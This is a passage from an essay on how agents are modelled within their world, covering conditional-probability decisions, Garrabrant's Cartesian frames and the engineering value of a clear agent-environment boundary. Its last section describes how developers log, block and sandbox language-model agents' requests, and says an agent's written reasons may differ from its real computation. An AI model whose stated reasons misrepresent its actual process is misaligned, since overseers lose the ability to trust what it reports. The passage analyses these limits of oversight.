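If we move another 0.01 of probability to a universe in which the agent picks at random and each bill pays its face value, two equally likely universes remain when the agent supposes that it takes the ten. Their payoffs are 4 and 10, which average 7, so the agent takes the ten. Its choice depends on how it divides a small amount of belief among universes it considers very unlikely.

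The main drawback of putting the agent inside the model is that the designer no longer specifies what follows each action, so the agent has to derive it from beliefs about universes in which it acts differently.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for using conditional probabilities despite this, because these probabilities allow the kind of cooperation in the example and match what current foundation models estimate. Such models don't easily allow interventions, so setting an action usually means conditioning on it.

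### The boundary as one choice among several

Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests instead that the split between agent and environment is one of many ways to describe a world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of option and environment. One can draw it as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

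Garrabrant's example is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. The table has two rows, "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and two columns, "rain" and "sun". If the agent can see the weather first, the table gains two rows: carrying the umbrella only in rain, and carrying it only in sun. One could call the original rows actions and the new ones policies, but the theory equally allows the new rows, "match the weather" and "do the opposite", to be the basic options from which the original rows are built.

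In Newcomb's problem, the better option can depend on whether the model treats the agent's action or its policy as the free input. If the rows of the payoff table are the two actions and the columns are "box full" and "box empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. If the rows are policies and the model includes a perfect predictor, the table has only one column, in which one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

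Garrabrant also proves that an agent in a frame cannot both observe and control the same fact if the frame contains at least one possible environment. If it could, it could make the fact false exactly when it observed the fact to be true. The agent therefore cannot base its choice of action on already knowing what it will choose. The free input of a world model has the same restriction. A frame can also include an environment in which the agent never exists. In one example, a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so the agent cannot ensure that it has an umbrella, only that it has one if there is no meteor.

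Cartesian frames provide a way to compare different boundaries between agent and environment, and to see which facts stay the same when the boundary moves. They assume that the agent can choose freely among its options. They don't provide a method for finding an agent in a physical description of the world or for choosing an action.

### The engineering case for a clear boundary

Even if the boundary between agent and world is a matter of choice, engineers have good reasons to draw it clearly. A world model with a free action can serve many goals, because the laws of motion don't depend on what the robot is trying to do. An engineer can replace the policy without retraining the model, simulate a dangerous action, or find out whether a failure came from a bad prediction or a bad choice. These tasks are harder with a joint model because the old policy is part of what the network has learned.

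*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* makes a similar case for language-model agents, where the boundary lies between the model and the software that carries out its requests. Because all requests must pass through that software in a readable form, developers can log them, block them, limit their frequency or run them in isolation. They can also change permissions without retraining the model.

The boundary has drawbacks there too. Small changes in how the software formats its messages can change the agent's behaviour, and a poor interface can hide the model's capabilities. The model's written reasons may also differ from the computation that produced its request, so the exchange can look more transparent than it is. The paper predicts that the boundary will weaken as developers train agents on the results of their own tool use. Decisions about when to stop, what to remember and how to recover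 from an error then move from the software into the network, even if the interface between them stays the same.
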